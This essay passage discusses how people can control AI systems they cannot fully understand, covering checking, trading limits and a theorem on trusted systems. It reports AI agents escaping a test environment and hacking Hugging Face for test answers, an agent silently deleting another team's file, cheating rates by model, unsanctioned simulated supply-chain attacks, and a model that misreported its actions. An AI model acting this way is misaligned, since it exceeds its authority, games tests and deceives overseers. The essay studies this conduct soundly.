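| No understanding | A pocket calculator | Knight Capital's order router, 2012 |
| Understanding, by Avigad's standard | Claude, working with Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026 |

Alpöge set Claude's aim, chose among its suggestions and could stop whenever he liked, and Lean checked the result. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the news site InternetUA, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

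Searle would say that no machine belongs in the bottom row, but people can fill it. An airline pilot understands flying and follows the instructions of air traffic controllers. Nick Leeson understood futures trading well enough to hide £827 million of losses from his employer, Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995.

### How models behaved in 2026

If superior ability made systems uncontrollable, we would expect the most capable models to behave worst. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, suggests that it is not so simple. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.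 The results for eight of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least, while Google's three models cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%. Differences this large suggest that developers have considerable influence over how their models behave. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a model would still cheat in about 8,000 of a million similar tasks. A model might also behave better when it recognizes a scenario as a test.

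More capable versions are not always better behaved, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a simulated cybersecurity test of an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. In the test, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than two of its predecessors did. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts but doesn't establish what it would achieve in normal use.

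OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and one of whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). About seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the version with the lowest cheating rate in the table.

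Control worked in this case, because tests found a problem and the company held the model back. But the company stopped the model before customers depended on it, which is when stopping a system is easiest. The company making the decision also earns money by releasing models, and its tests could find only the kinds of misconduct they were designed to detect.

### What it costs to check each task

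People who cannot predict what a system will do can still control how they use its results if they can check them first. This is easiest for proofs, because the proof checker Lean can verify every step before anyone relies on the result, although people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they intended. If the proof passes, the theorem is true even if the system that wrote the proof is unreliable or malicious.

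Nobody can check a forecast until after the event, when it may be too late, and some forecasts can never be checked. Suppose a system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing unless the government lends it money. If the government lends the money and the bank survives, nobody can find out whether it would have failed without the loan.

A good record helps only if the system treats important questions like the others. Suppose it forecasts honestly on 999 questions and deliberately misleads people on one. The misleading forecast would raise its average Brier score by at most 0.001, which nobody would notice. A person could do the same, but institutions rarely let one person answer all their questions.

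A trading policy is harder still to check. Its profits depend partly on luck, and a record long enough to rule luck out may take many years. By then the market will have changed, and developers will probably have replaced the program several times. The program's trades also move prices, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Even a long record of success may be a poor guide to future results, because one new piece of code can cause disastrous losses, as it did at Knight Capital.

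Regulators therefore rely on limits. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls, such as blocking orders above a set dollar amount. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalized for breaking this rule. Such a limit can restrain a trading program even if nobody understands its strategy, as long as the limit functions correctly and the program cannot get around it.

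### A theorem about trusted systems

Checking would be unnecessary if a system never gave a wrong answer and everyone knew it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system must fail to solve some problems that people can solve. They use three terms in a strict sense:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know".
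- A system is trusted if a group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system can be all three. The proof adapts ideas of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In the simplest version, the task is a form of the halting problem: does a given program always finish? Let A be an accurate, trusted system that always gives some reply, and always the same one to the same question. Now write a program G that works as follows:

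1. G asks A whether G always finishes.
2. If A replies "yes", G runs forever.
3. If A replies anything else, G stops at once.

If A replied "yes", G would run forever and A would be wrong. But A is accurate, so it does not reply "yes", and G therefore stops at once. This means G always finishes, so "no" would also be false and A has to reply "don't know". The people who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always finishes. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

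The people's proof relies on trusting that A is accurate, so if A is not, their conclusion may be wrong. A cannot safely make the same assumption. If it used that assumption to conclude that G finishes, answering "yes" would make the answer false. Developers could teach A the right answer for G, but that would create a new system, A′, and someone could write a new G that queries A′.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to finding routes through networks, and to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. They also prove a version for systems that only have to give roughly correct probabilities. For any such system that always replies, even if only to decline, there is a program that the system must decline to answer about, even though the program provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

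The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish it from older arguments by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that tried to show this. A person would be in A's position if a program asked for her opinion and then did the opposite. The problems the theorem relies on are also very unusual, since they refer to the system that has to solve them. An accurate and trusted system might still answer every question that anyone cares about, including whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The theorem also does not rule out a human-level system that is right nearly all the time, which would be enough for most purposes.

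The theorem also does not imply that people cannot control a superior system. A system that replies "don't know" about G is no harder to correct or switch off than any other. The theorem matters mainly for predicting what programs will do. Suppose a company uses A to certify that programs are harmless before running them. A will not certify some programs that people could prove harmless. If the company doesn't run those programs, it loses some useful software but keeps control.

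### Relying on reasoning that nobody can examine

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, worries about a more gradual loss of control. An AI system might advise an institution on military supplies, financial risk or the power grid, and be right so often that the institution can no longer manage without it. When it makes an important recommendation, the people responsible may be unable to ask what it optimized or what evidence it left out, because nobody is left who could judge the answer. They could still switch it off, but that could be too disruptive to consider.

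Park writes about US mathematics, where funding cuts have reduced the number of people in training. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. He argues that people learn to find errors in formal reasoning only through years of practice, so a country that loses people with this skill cannot quickly replace them.

As a remedy, Park proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims on which a serious decision depends in a form a machine can check, so that auditors can verify them without trusting the system's own explanation. He admits that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or address the wrong objective or a badly worded question. He describes an attempt to have an automated system formalize a recent AI result in geometry. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary mathematics, so the system filled the gaps with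 placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

Controlling an AI system by demanding proofs works much better for some decisions than for others. A bank could demand a proof that a trading program will never risk more than a set amount, but no one can prove that the price of oil will fall.

One reply to Park is that institutions have always relied on reasoning they cannot examine. Doctors relied on trials when they prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. A bank cannot examine its best trader's thinking, so it uses records, limits and second opinions. None of these checks requires an explanation, and a persuasive explanation may mislead people if it does not match what the system did.

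Control doesn't always require understanding, and doctors used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. But aspirin is the same substance every year, so old trials remain informative, whereas developers replace AI models every few months, and tests of an old model may not apply to the new one. Different doctors also make different mistakes, but if a thousand hospitals use copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day, and a second opinion from another copy will not reveal it. Institutions that rely on a single model need some way to carry on without it, such as staff who still practice doing its work.

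Knight Capital's engineers could read all of the code that was losing their firm money, but they misread the problem and made it worse. Access to a system's reasoning therefore helps only if someone can understand it in time.
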